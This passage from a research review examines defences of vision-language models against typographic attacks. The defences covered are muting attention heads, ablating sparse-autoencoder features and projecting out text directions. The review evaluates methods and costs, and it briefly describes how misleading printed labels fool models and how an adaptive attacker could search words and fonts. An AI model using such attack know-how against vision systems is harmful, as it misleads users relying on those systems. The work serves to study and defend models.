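| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

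The selected heads beat all 20 random sets on each of the five encoders. A randomly chosen set would do this on a single encoder about one time in 21, so luck is very unlikely to explain all five results. On ViT-bigG/14, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected heads.

Muting random heads is a much stronger control than the random ablations in the SAE experiments, because it clearly affects the model. One random set on ViT-B/16 lowered clean accuracy by 62 points. Some late heads are evidently essential for recognising objects, so a good selection method has to avoid them as well as find the heads that read text. Muting randomly chosen heads can also give considerable protection against typographic attacks, so a 10-point gain reported without such a control would be weak evidence for a defence's selection method.

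### Dyslexify: finding heads from attention alone

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, ICLR 2026) also mutes heads but uses no dictionary. The researchers first trained linear classifiers to predict the printed word from the class token at each layer. By the last layer, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate in every encoder. Attention steps generally raised this accuracy and MLP steps tended to lower it, so the researchers focused on attention heads.

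They then scored each head by where the class token looks. For an image with text on a known set of patches $M$, the score is the share of the head's attention to the image that falls on the text:

$$T=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}a_j}{\sum_{j\ge1}a_j}.$$

Each head's score was totaled over 10,000 photographs with text printed along the bottom edge. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network.

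A high score only makes a head a candidate. The method tests heads from the highest score down, muting each one along with those already selected. Muting a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. A head is kept if muting it raises accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with printed words. The search stops when the next head would bring the total accuracy loss on clean photographs to 1 point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. This procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 heads in the larger encoders.

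The researchers report that accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 9 to 31 on Disentangling and 15 to 22 on PAINT. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by at most 0.7 points, and for ViT-B it rose by 0.6. The search had used ImageNet-100 to limit the loss of clean accuracy, so other datasets are a fairer test of that loss. ViT-L's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food.

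The method also worked on a medical model for classifying skin lesions. Adding misleading words to the images in one melanoma dataset lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and muting the heads raised it to 81.4%.

Blurring text in images did better than *Dyslexify* on synthetic attacks. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues blurred any text that a detector found in each image. On ImageNet-100 photographs with printed words, accuracy across the five encoders averaged 76.8% with blurring, 72.4% with *Dyslexify* and 52.3% with no defence. Blurring kept accuracy on clean photographs within 0.3 points of the original. The researchers point out that blurring needs an extra detection step for every image, while muting heads adds no processing once someone has found them. Clear printed words in standard fonts are also easy for a detector to find. The researchers did not report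 the same comparison on photographs of handwritten notes.

It is hard to say whether *Dyslexify* or the sparse-feature method chooses better heads. Liu and colleagues' methods score higher on average on RTA-100, but *Dyslexify* does better on ViT-L/14, with 71.0% in its original paper against 66.2% for label-free selection and 67.7% for the Text Attribution Score. Results also vary between runs. On ViT-g/14, *Dyslexify* scored 62.0% in the original paper, and 67.0% and 59.9% in two reruns by Liu and colleagues. Differences of a few points between the methods could easily come from how they were run.

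The two methods can also reach similar results with different heads. In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score is in layer 6 of 12, outside the late layers that Liu and colleagues searched. Their label-free selection still scored 66.1% on RTA-100 with that encoder, close to the 68.3% that *Dyslexify* reports. Information about the written word probably reaches the class token by several routes.

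### What the sparse features contribute

To test their design, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary transcoders with the same number of features on the same data, and assigned each feature to the head that contributed most to it. They also tried a gradient score that ranks heads directly, without a dictionary. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the object accuracy recovered by muting each head alone. The last two columns give the gain in percentage points from muting the chosen heads together, where the researchers tested this.

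| Method of ranking heads | Rank correlation, ViT-B/16 | Rank correlation, ViT-H/14 | Gain, ViT-B/16 | Gain, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Attribution Score, per-head dictionary | 0.569 | 0.350 | +12.5 | +15.3 |
| Text Attribution Score, ordinary dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | +14.4 | +17.6 |
| Gradient score, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | not tested | not tested |
| Clarity Score, per-head dictionary | 0.712 | 0.404 | +19.1 | +14.9 |
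| Clarity Score, ordinary dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | not tested | not tested |

When images with added text are available, the ordinary dictionary ranks the heads as well as the per-head dictionary does and gives slightly larger gains, while the gradient score ranks them better than either dictionary.

The per-head dictionary helps only when heads must be selected without text examples. Clarity Scores from the ordinary dictionary rank the heads much worse than those from the per-head dictionary, and on ViT-H/14 hardly better than chance, because each of its features draws on many heads. A typical feature gets only 10% to 14% of its strength from its main head, compared with 6% to 8% under an even split, so assigning it to that head is close to arbitrary.

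The 0.712 figure also relies on 50,000 scoring images, and it isn't clear whether the ordinary dictionary had as many. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the per-head dictionary still reached 0.553 on ViT-B/16 and 0.374 on ViT-H/14 with only 1,000 images.

In their other paper, presented at ECCV 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned features with random directions. For each head, they drew directions from a normal distribution and averaged their normalised Text Attribution Scores. Muting the heads whose scores stood out gave an average accuracy of 71.7% on RTA-100 over the same five encoders, compared with 70.8% for the trained dictionary using the same score. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Finding the heads took between 8 and 46 seconds per encoder. *Dyslexify*, run on the full ImageNet-100 training set, took over an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven hours for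 ViT-H, though on different hardware.

The researchers explain this as a lottery in which some random directions happen to align with a text concept. But they average over all the directions, whether or not they align with anything, and a short calculation suggests a simpler explanation. Let $o$ be the head's output for the class token, and let $u$ be a random direction whose $d$ entries are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. The average positive slope for patch $j$ is then

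$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;a_j\langle v_j-o,\,u\rangle)\bigr]=\frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}} .$$

This depends only on how much the head attends to the patch and how far the patch's value vector lies from the head's output, not on any particular concept. The formula is an approximation because the actual score takes the ratio of text to other patches before averaging over directions. *Dyslexify* uses the attention weight $a_j$ alone, so the random-direction score is roughly the *Dyslexify* score with extra weight for patches whose content differs from the rest of the head's output.

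The ordinary dictionary may have done as well as the per-head one for the same reason. If almost any set of directions gives a similar ranking, their source matters little.

The dictionary therefore has a limited practical advantage. Label-free selection does not need images with text on them, but these are easy to make by printing words on photographs, and the random-direction method needs only 1,280 of them. The learned features are more useful for understanding what the heads do. Examining them showed that most text-reading features in the late layers respond to particular words, which neither attention weights nor random directions could have revealed.

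### Muting heads compared with ablating features

Muting heads should protect better than ablating features, partly because muting a head stops whatever word it carries, even if the dictionary has no feature for that word or leaves part of it in the reconstruction error.

Timing may matter too, because Joseph and colleagues ablated text features only after the last layer, too late to undo any effect of the word on earlier processing. Muting a head keeps the information it carries about the word from reaching the class token, so later layers have less of that information to use.

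On the other hand, muting a head removes everything it brings from the image, including anything useful about the object. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-VL-2B, a generative model. The two heads with the highest reading scores attend to the subtitle of a cartoon when the prompt asks for a transcription of the text, but to the mouse when it asks which animal is in the picture. The comparison with CLIP is loose, because the heads in its image encoder never receive a prompt, but the example shows that a head with one of the highest reading scores in a model can also do other work.

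The published scores seem to favour muting heads, but Joseph and colleagues tested only ViT-B/32, which is not among Liu and colleagues' five encoders. Both groups used Defense-Prefix as a baseline, so their results on RTA-100 can be roughly compared.

| Method | Encoder | Method (%) | Defense-Prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features ablated | ViT-B/32 | 72 | 73 |
| Heads muted (label-free) | ViT-B/16 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
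| Heads muted (label-free) | ViT-L/14 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Heads muted (label-free) | ViT-H/14 | 75.2 | 63.5 |
| Heads muted (label-free) | ViT-g/14 | 67.2 | 58.1 |
| Heads muted (label-free) | ViT-bigG/14 | 74.7 | 67.8 |

On the two small encoders, muting attention heads and ablating SAE features both perform about as well as Defense-Prefix. Muting heads outperforms Defense-Prefix only on the larger encoders, where nobody has reported results for SAE ablation. The advantage could come from acting on heads, or from something about larger encoders that would help feature ablation just as much.

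*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is finer than muting whole heads and needs no dictionary. The method searches OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 for the connections between heads and MLPs that carry an attack. For each component involved, it averages the difference between the component's activations on attacked and original images, then subtracts the part of its activations that lies in the direction of that average. With large printed words on ImageNet photographs, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and object accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random sets of connections of the same size had no such effect.

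Clean accuracy fell much more when the words were printed on a border around the image, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Żukowska and colleagues built their circuits for 13 known attack words, so it is unclear how well the method would handle an unexpected one. They used none of the three collections of real photographs, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Joseph and colleagues, even though both groups worked on ViT-B/32.

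None of these studies tested its defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme warping, very low contrast or handwriting might get past a fixed set of muted heads. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever combination fools the model.

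No study has yet ablated features and muted heads in the same encoder. The per-head transcoders would make this fairly easy, because each of their features belongs to a known head. A researcher could zero only the high-scoring text features in the selected heads, then mute the same heads completely, and compare the two methods on object accuracy and clean accuracy. If muting protected better, the dictionary's features must not capture all of the word. If ablating the features protected equally well and reduced clean accuracy less, that would be a practical reason to train the dictionary.

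## Text-reading features in the language model of a vision-language model

The defences described so far act inside CLIP's image encoder. A generative vision-language model passes the encoder's output to a language model, so a defence could instead remove the written word at that later stage. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) found 1,070 text-reading features in the language model of PaliGemma 2. Removing any one of the top five lowered scores on reading tests by 10 to 28 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether removing these features protects the model against typographic attacks.

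In these models, the image tokens come before the question in the language model's input. Attention lets the question's tokens collect information from the image tokens, and the model then generates its answer one text token at a time. A feature that fires at a text position therefore reflects what the model has extracted from the image while handling the question, and need not correspond to any particular image patch.

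### Comparing a language model before and after multimodal training

The method, called MMDiff, starts from SAEs trained on the text-only language model. PaliGemma 2 uses the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and Google had already published an SAE with 16,384 features for each of that model's 26 layers. Batra and colleagues continued training these SAEs on PaliGemma 2's activations as it processed 50,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard question-answering dataset. Feature 500 in a new SAE is therefore an updated version of feature 500 in the original, and the two can be compared directly.

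The training loss included only text positions. The researchers explain that image tokens differ from the text the dictionary was learned from, and that fitting them rotates many early-layer features so far that the comparison is no longer meaningful. When they measured reconstruction error on LLaVA-MORE, another vision-language model, SAEs trained on text positions left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.7% for image positions.

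MMDiff then keeps the features that pass two tests. The first measures how far a feature's decoder direction turned during retraining:

$$c_j=\cos\bigl(d_j^{\,\text{text-only}},\,d_j^{\,\text{multimodal}}\bigr).$$

A feature passes the first test if its cosine is in the lowest quarter. For PaliGemma 2, the cutoff was 0.881, which corresponds to a turn of about 28 degrees. A feature passes the second test if its mean squared activation on questions with images exceeds 0.01. About 85,000 of the 426,000 features passed both tests.

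Many of these features changed little, although Batra and colleagues describe them as altered by multimodal training. In a separate check, the researchers matched every feature in the new dictionary to its closest counterpart in the old one and classed 96.4% as preserved. The remaining 3.6% is about 15,000 features, so at least four fifths of the 85,000 "adapted" features were also classed as preserved.

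Some of the turning is also noise from training. When the researchers retrained eight layers between 4 and 15 with a different random seed, about 16% of the features had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. The features they highlight for spatial reasoning were more stable, with an average of 0.98. The test did not cover the reading features, which are in layers 17 to 21.

### Picking out the reading features

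To find the features involved in reading, the researchers compared two sets of questions. One was the general VQAv2 set. The other consisted of questions such as "What does the sign say?" about images with legible text. For each feature, they computed the share of tokens on which it fires, $p_{\text{read}}$ for reading questions and $p_{\text{base}}$ for general ones. A feature had to satisfy

$$p_{\text{read}}-p_{\text{base}}\ge 0.05
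\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{p_{\text{read}}/(1-p_{\text{read}})}{p_{\text{base}}/(1-p_{\text{base}})}\ge 3 .$$

The second quantity is the odds ratio. A feature that fires on 8% of tokens in reading questions and 2% of tokens in general questions passes, with a gap of 0.06 and an odds ratio of 4.3.

The gap rule excludes most features for particular words. To pass, a feature has to fire on at least one in twenty tokens across all the reading questions. A feature for the word "taxi" might have a very high odds ratio, but it would fire too rarely to pass unless taxis were very common in the dataset. The 1,070 features must therefore respond to something broader, such as writing in general, digits, or the task of reading. Joseph and colleagues' selection rule for CLIP had a similar bias, because it averaged activations over many different words.

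A feature might also pass because it responds to words like "sign" and "say" in the question. To exclude these features, the researchers replaced the question with neutral prompts, such as "Describe this image" and "What is happening in this image?", and kept the features that still fired. This test is lenient, because a feature needs an activation above 0.01 on only one of the five prompts. Passing it shows that a feature doesn't depend entirely on the wording of the question. But because the image stays the same, the test doesn't measure how much the feature depends on the writing in the image.

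An experiment in the appendix addresses the second point by keeping the question and changing the image. Across 300 examples per feature, replacing the image with another from the same set reduced the average activation of the highlighted reading features by 16.6%. Random noise reduced it by 28.7%, and a plain grey image by 36.8%.

The researchers correctly conclude that the features depend on the image, but 63% of the activation remained when there was nothing to read. Much of that presumably comes from the question, so a feature like this may partly represent the fact that the user is asking about text. That would limit its value as a defence, because in a typographic attack the user typically asks about an object and doesn't mention the writing.

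### Removing one feature at a time

The researchers removed a feature by projecting its decoder direction out of the activations. They did this in every layer after the attention step, after the MLP and on the layer's final output, so that later steps couldn't add the direction back. PaliGemma 2 therefore needs 78 projections for each text token. The researchers left the image tokens unchanged.

The table shows the effect of removing each of the top five features. The reading scores come from OCRBench, and all figures are changes in percentage points.

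| Kind of text | Reading that kind of text | General questions about images | Yes/no questions that need no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in everyday scenes | −28.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Text in everyday scenes | −16.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Meaningless strings | −16.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Strings of digits | −14.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Irregular text | −10.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Reading scores fell by 16.9 points on average, while scores on general questions changed by at most 1.6. Such a large and selective effect from a single direction in a 2,304-dimensional space is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it reads.

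The size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports a score for each feature only on the category assigned to it, so the drop for all of OCRBench could be much smaller. It also gives changes without the original scores. A 28-point drop would cut a score of 60% nearly in half but a score of 90% by only about a third. Some categories are also small. OCRBench has only 50 images of irregular text, so the 10-point drop amounts to five images, and five changed answers would all go the same way by chance about one time in 16.

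The top features are probably not typical of the 1,070 either. The same paper removed features linked to harmful requests, and there it reports both kinds of average. The top feature in each of six categories reduced the rate of harmful answers by 24 points on average, but the average over all 1,061 candidates was 9.7. The paper gives no comparable average for reading. (The safety result is easy to mistake for a defence against typographic attacks because the abstract describes it as a reduction in attack success. Those attacks combine an instruction and an image that together make a harmful request. They don't use misleading labels.)

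### Whether the effect is specific to reading

In OCRBench, the model must write out what it reads, which is sometimes a nonsense string or a row of digits. The second control uses yes/no questions, and the first probably does too, as in the paper's other experiments. Damage to the model's ability to produce exact strings would therefore lower its OCRBench scores but barely affect its yes/no answers. This is plausible because the five features are in the last third of the network, close to where it produces its next word. Batra and colleagues also report that removing some of the safety features made the model's output collapse.

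A simple control would be to type the same strings into the question and ask the model to copy them. If removing a feature stopped the model from reading the strings in an image but left copying intact, the feature would be specific to reading. If reading and copying both failed, the feature would have more to do with writing out characters.

Projecting out the direction at every layer also makes the result harder to interpret, because a direction used for reading text in layer 17 may do something different in layer 3, and the intervention removes it from both. Ablating the feature's activation only at its own layer would show how much of the drop comes from the feature itself.

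The paper's other controls used spatial features, which respond to relations such as "left of" and "behind". One control tested whether all the selection steps are necessary. The researchers chose features for PaliGemma 2 using different combinations of steps, removed those features one at a time, and measured accuracy on spatial and general questions.

| How the features were chosen | Spatial questions | General questions |
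|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more often on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, and still fire with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Fire more often on spatial questions, turned, and respond to images | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All the steps | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the test for turned directions, removing features damaged the model's answers to every kind of question. The test may work mainly by excluding general-purpose features, which multimodal training would probably change little. That would explain why the test is useful even though most of the features it keeps barely turned.

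The comparison may make the full method look better than it is. The table of spatial features ranks them by how far accuracy fell, and the paper doesn't say whether the same ranking determined which features to report. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier paper from the same group (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it did. It lists eleven spatial features for LLaVA-MORE, and the later paper reports the ten with the largest drops. Choosing features by their effect on a test makes their average effect look larger than it would be on new questions.

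Random features are a weak control here, as they were in the SAE experiments on CLIP. Removing the spatial or safety features and measuring the OCRBench score would be more informative. The researchers already had these features for the same model but report no such test.

In the remaining control, the researchers trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from random starting values and ranked its features by odds ratio. The top ten spatial features fired on every example, and removing them had no effect. The paper concludes that ordinary SAE training doesn't recover features that influence behaviour, but the result shows only that this ranking failed on one SAE. A feature that is always on can still get a high odds ratio, so other rankings might have found useful features in the same SAE.

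### Turning reading up

Batra and colleagues also tried to improve reading by strengthening the features. Their baseline was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer. The vector is the average difference between activations for correct answers and activations for distorted versions of those answers. Their own method adds such vectors at several layers, together with the decoder direction of one reading feature. They tested both methods on the version of PaliGemma 2 without instruction tuning, using four-option multiple-choice questions.

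CAA raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and the new method raised it by 4.0. Most of the difference came from feature 13602 in layer 17, where the gain was 2.9 points with CAA and 10.6 with the new method. For the other four features, the average gains were 2.0 and 2.4 points, and for one of them the new method did slightly worse than CAA.

The experiment can't show how much the features contributed, because the new method also intervenes at more layers. The researchers separated the two changes for spatial questions but not for reading. On spatial questions, single-layer CAA gained 9.0 points, the extra layers added 1.8, and the feature directions added another 1.8.

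### Features for particular words

The rule that selected the 1,070 features would miss features for single words, but such features exist in language models that receive images. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model, using both image and text tokens. They had a larger vision-language model describe what the images that activated each feature most strongly had in common. One feature fired on the word "Barcelona" on street signs, and another on "Los" on traffic signs.

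The researchers clamped these two features to high values to correct a mistake. LLaVA-NeXT had answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin, although the map in the image didn't show Bolivia. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on information from its training, and that turning up a reading feature would make it use the map's labels. With the "Barcelona" feature clamped, the model answered that Bolivia was "not shown in its entirety". With the "Los" feature clamped, it answered that the map didn't show whether Bolivia covered part of the basin, and then began to explain where Bolivia is.

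Zhang and colleagues say that the hallucination disappears, but the first answer still implies that part of Bolivia is on the map, and the second returns to general knowledge. Like Pach and colleagues, they substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the original activations, which could explain part of the change. They used one image and two features selected because they helped, so this is more an illustration than a test. If clamping these features does make the model rely more on written text, clamping them during a typographic attack would strengthen the attack.

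Another of their features fired on both the written word "hungry" and people eating, much as the "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP responds to both the name and the character. When they clamped this feature and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about greed.

Naghashyar and colleagues applied their selection method to reading in LLaVA-MORE and found a feature in layer 25 that fires on text on shopfronts and clothing. The attention heads that contribute most to it attend to the letters. They gave examples but did not measure reading, and they removed only spatial features, not this one.

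SAEs for other models would allow a wider search. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. These would be good candidates because Gemma 3 is vulnerable to handwritten labels at every size that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of a vision-language model, using a mix of image and text tokens, to find features that the two share. For Qwen-VL-Chat, *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 16, but studied it with CLEVR, a dataset whose computer-generated scenes contain simple shapes and no writing.

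### The missing test against typographic attacks

No one appears to have removed any of these features while showing the model a misleading label. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* page on Hugging Face offers the retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, and attacked images are also available. Lu and colleagues drew 200 from each of three collections, SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF, for their experiments on generative models.

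Removing a text-reading feature would probably be only a partial defence. PaliGemma 2 probably still answered many reading questions after losing one feature, and an attack can succeed if the model picks up enough of the written word to outweigh the object in the image. Removing several features together might work better, but Batra and colleagues removed them one at a time. Their method also leaves the image tokens unchanged, so the written word remains available to every later text token, and the model could still pick it up through directions that the projection doesn't cover.

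The features could also be better chosen for defence. Batra and colleagues looked for features that are more active when the user asks about text, but a defence needs features that represent the written word when the user asks about something else. Zhang and colleagues' method for tracing the Bolivia answer could find them. It estimates how much setting each feature to zero at each token would change the gap between two possible answers. For a clock with a note reading "taxi", the two answers would be "taxi" and "clock", and the defence would remove the features that favour "taxi".

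A good test would include versions of each image in which the note carries a harmless word or meaningless characters. Lu and colleagues made such edits, for example replacing "pen" with "object". If removing a feature helped only when the note named a wrong object, the feature would probably carry the word's meaning. A similar gain on all the versions would suggest that removing the feature had changed the model's answers more generally. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) looks for the point where written words enter the language model, using a method that doesn't need an SAE, and proposes this method as a way to assess how vulnerable a model is to hostile text in images.

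## What suppressing text costs

Suppressing text can make a vision-language model less accurate on ordinary images, remove some or all of its ability to read, and weaken unrelated skills such as counting. Researchers who defended CLIP mainly measured the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which was small. The best measurements of the other two effects come from generative models, where the loss of reading ability was usually large and the damage to other skills ranged from almost none to near-total failure.

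### What the CLIP tests left out

The CLIP defences typically lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by about a point or less. But an encoder could completely lose its ability to read and still score nearly the same, because CLIP can classify most of these photographs without reading anything.

Liu and colleagues state that muting script-sensitive heads makes a model worse at legitimate reading of text in scenes, and they leave measuring the loss to future work. Hufe and colleagues recommend their *Dyslexify* models for uses where manipulation is a greater concern than reading. That advice is sensible, but someone who needs both robustness and reading has no figure for how much reading ability is lost.

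The loss of reading ability is hard to measure partly because CLIP can't answer questions in words. Lu and colleagues tested defences on 1,000 questions that require reading, half from TextVQA and half from ST-VQA, but left out Defense-Prefix and *Dyslexify* for this reason. A simpler test would be to show CLIP a printed word and have it choose among captions that name only words, such as "the word 'taxi'" and "the word 'pizza'". With no object among the options, a wrong answer would mean that CLIP could no longer recognise the word, not just that it ranked the object higher.

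Researchers can properly test how well generative models read, but Liu and colleagues did not. They muted heads in the image encoders of several generative models and tested the models on RIO-Bench, which has both object and reading questions. In their training-free study, accuracy on attacked images rose from 62.95% to 63.92% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and accuracy on clean images changed by between −0.3% and +0.6% across the models. The label-free study used four sets of object questions from the benchmark and none of its reading questions.

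### Removing the directions that carry text

The fullest measurements of lost reading and damage to other skills are in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, by Steinberg and Gal (2026). They used everyday photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the text painted out. They then ran both versions through a generative model and took the difference between the activations at each layer of its language model:

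$$\Delta h = h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{painted out}} .$$

They used principal component analysis on 315 such pairs to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variance. To suppress reading, they projected the leading directions out of the activations of every token, whereas Batra and colleagues had not changed the image tokens in PaliGemma 2.

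Painting over part of a photograph could itself leave traces. To control for this, Steinberg and Gal painted over boxes that contained no text and repeated the procedure. The resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the original directions seem to represent text.

They measured reading on other photographs from the same dataset, and used separate tests for counting, spatial reasoning and answering general questions about real scenes. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

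| Layers edited | Directions removed | Loss of reading (points) | Counting (%) | Spatial reasoning (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| 17–19 | 5 | 56.2 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| 18 | 5 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 62.0 |
| 16–20 | 3 | 76.3 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| 16–20 | 1 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 65.0 |

The paper's main figures for reading loss and side effects come from different edits. The largest reading loss it reports, 69.6 points, comes from editing layer 18 alone (the table above, from the paper's appendix, has 72.7 for that layer). That edit also lowered accuracy on general questions by 13 points. The mild side effects the paper highlights come from editing layers 17 to 19, which caused a smaller reading loss of 56.2 points.

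The three-direction edit to layers 16 to 20 is a better example of a clean removal. It lowered the reading score by 76.3 points, but spatial reasoning by only 1 point and general questions by 2, and counting improved.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Editing layers 17 to 19 damaged reading less than editing layer 18 alone, even though that range includes layer 18. Removing three directions from layers 16 to 20 damaged reading less than removing only the first. Two of the paper's tables also give inconsistent results for counting. For layer 19, the change works out to a gain of 4.8 points from one table but is listed as a gain of 0.2 in the other. For layers 17 to 20 with three directions removed, it works out to a gain of 2.1 points from one table but is listed as a loss of 3.5 in the other.

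The small differences may also be noise. All the spatial and general scores for this model are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. If so, the one-point gain on general questions is only two more correct answers. Steinberg and Gal also used these same scores to pick the best of more than a dozen settings, so the scores probably overstate how well that setting works.

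Steinberg and Gal suggest that counting improved because reading competes with other visual processing for space in the residual stream. Alternatively, digits or words in the counting photographs may sometimes have misled the model. Repeating the test on photographs without writing would help separate these explanations.

### Side effects in other models

Other models paid more for losing their ability to read. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after the edit.

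| Model | Layers edited | Directions removed | Counting (%) | Spatial reasoning (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |
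| InternVL3.5-4B | 19–22 | 5 | 78.9 → 78.4 | 69.2 → 65.5 | 64.0 → 65.0 |

After the same edit, Qwen3-VL 4B gained one point on general questions, while the 8B model lost 14. These results are not good evidence for Steinberg and Gal's suggestion that larger models separate reading from other skills more cleanly. If the test includes questions about street signs, some of the 8B model's loss could come from being less able to read, but this would apply to the 4B model as well.

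They also conclude that reading and general vision are tightly coupled in InternVL, because editing layer 2 or 3 damaged almost everything. Removing five directions at layer 2 reduced spatial accuracy to 4% and general accuracy to 6%, so the model had probably largely stopped giving usable answers.

The paper's own results for later layers suggest otherwise. Editing layers 19 to 22 lowered InternVL's reading score by 73.2 points, more than the 68.0 points from removing one direction at layer 2, and did little other damage. So InternVL's losses on every task came from the choice of layer, and its design doesn't seem to rule out removing reading with less damage to other tasks. The best layer to edit is therefore not always the one where a single edit reduces reading most.

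None of these experiments used attacked images, so they show how much removing text can hurt performance, but not how well it protects against attacks. The directions' effect also varies with the kind of text. Directions learned from everyday photographs lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by at most 30.8 points on OCRBench and at most 22.0 points on infographics.

### Heads that read also do other work

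Steinberg and Gal also ablated 93 of the 720 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-4B, chosen by how much more attention each gives to text than to the background. Ablating them lowered reading by 8.2 points and raised counting by 5.0. Ablating 93 random heads lowered reading by 2.1 points and counting by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. The improvement in counting therefore depends on which heads are ablated. The 8.2-point loss in reading is small compared with the loss from projection.

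Other researchers have removed much more of a model's reading ability by changing a smaller share of its heads. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* ranks heads by how strongly their output favours the printed word. Replacing the output of the top 10% with its average eliminated word reading in four generative models, while doing the same to random late heads had less effect. The models and reading tests differ from those of Steinberg and Gal, but the contrast suggests that a head's output indicates its role in reading better than its attention to text does.

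It is unclear whether such heads only read text in images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes OCR heads as functionally distinct from retrieval heads, which find and copy information from earlier in a text. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found substantial overlap between the two kinds. They ranked the heads of Qwen2-VL-2B twice, once for transcribing images and once for copying a sentence hidden in a long typed text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for ordinary text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas.

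Ablation showed that heads that transcribe text in images also help the model recall typed text. When Huangfu and colleagues switched off the 20 heads most involved in transcribing images of ordinary text, recall of the hidden typed sentence fell from 0.91 to 0.36. It fell to 0.40 when they switched off the heads for tables, and to 0.25 when they switched off those for formulas. A defence that switches off such heads could therefore stop a model from quoting a document that the user has typed in, and a test that uses only images would not reveal the problem.

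The newer Qwen3-VL-2B better separates transcribing images from recalling typed text. Ablating its top 20 heads for ordinary text raised the error rate in transcribing images from 0.012 to 0.409 but did not change recall from typed text. Ablating 27 heads lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.97. But for tables and formulas, ablating the top 27 heads lowered recall to 0.41 and 0.34.

In the same model, reading ability can decline suddenly. Ablating 10 heads for ordinary text raised the transcription error only to 0.028, but ablating 20 raised it to 0.409. A defence tested at one strength could therefore appear to have little effect on reading, even though a slightly stronger version would badly impair it.

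Damage to object recognition is harder to judge. Huangfu and colleagues ablated heads shared between reading and copying in Qwen2-VL-2B, then asked the model whether particular objects were present in images. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points, not significantly more than when they ablated random heads. However, they ablated only 6 to 15 heads, fewer than in the tests of copying, and the model only had to judge whether an object was there.

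Naming an object may depend more on these heads. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, redirecting the top reading heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers". If the model normally uses these heads to name objects, ablating them would damage the ability that a defence against typographic attacks should protect. Testing free naming after ablation would show whether this happens.

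### Reading in one question and ignoring text in the next

A robust model has to read a sign when asked what it says, but ignore misleading words when asked what object is present. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench to test both abilities on the same scenes.

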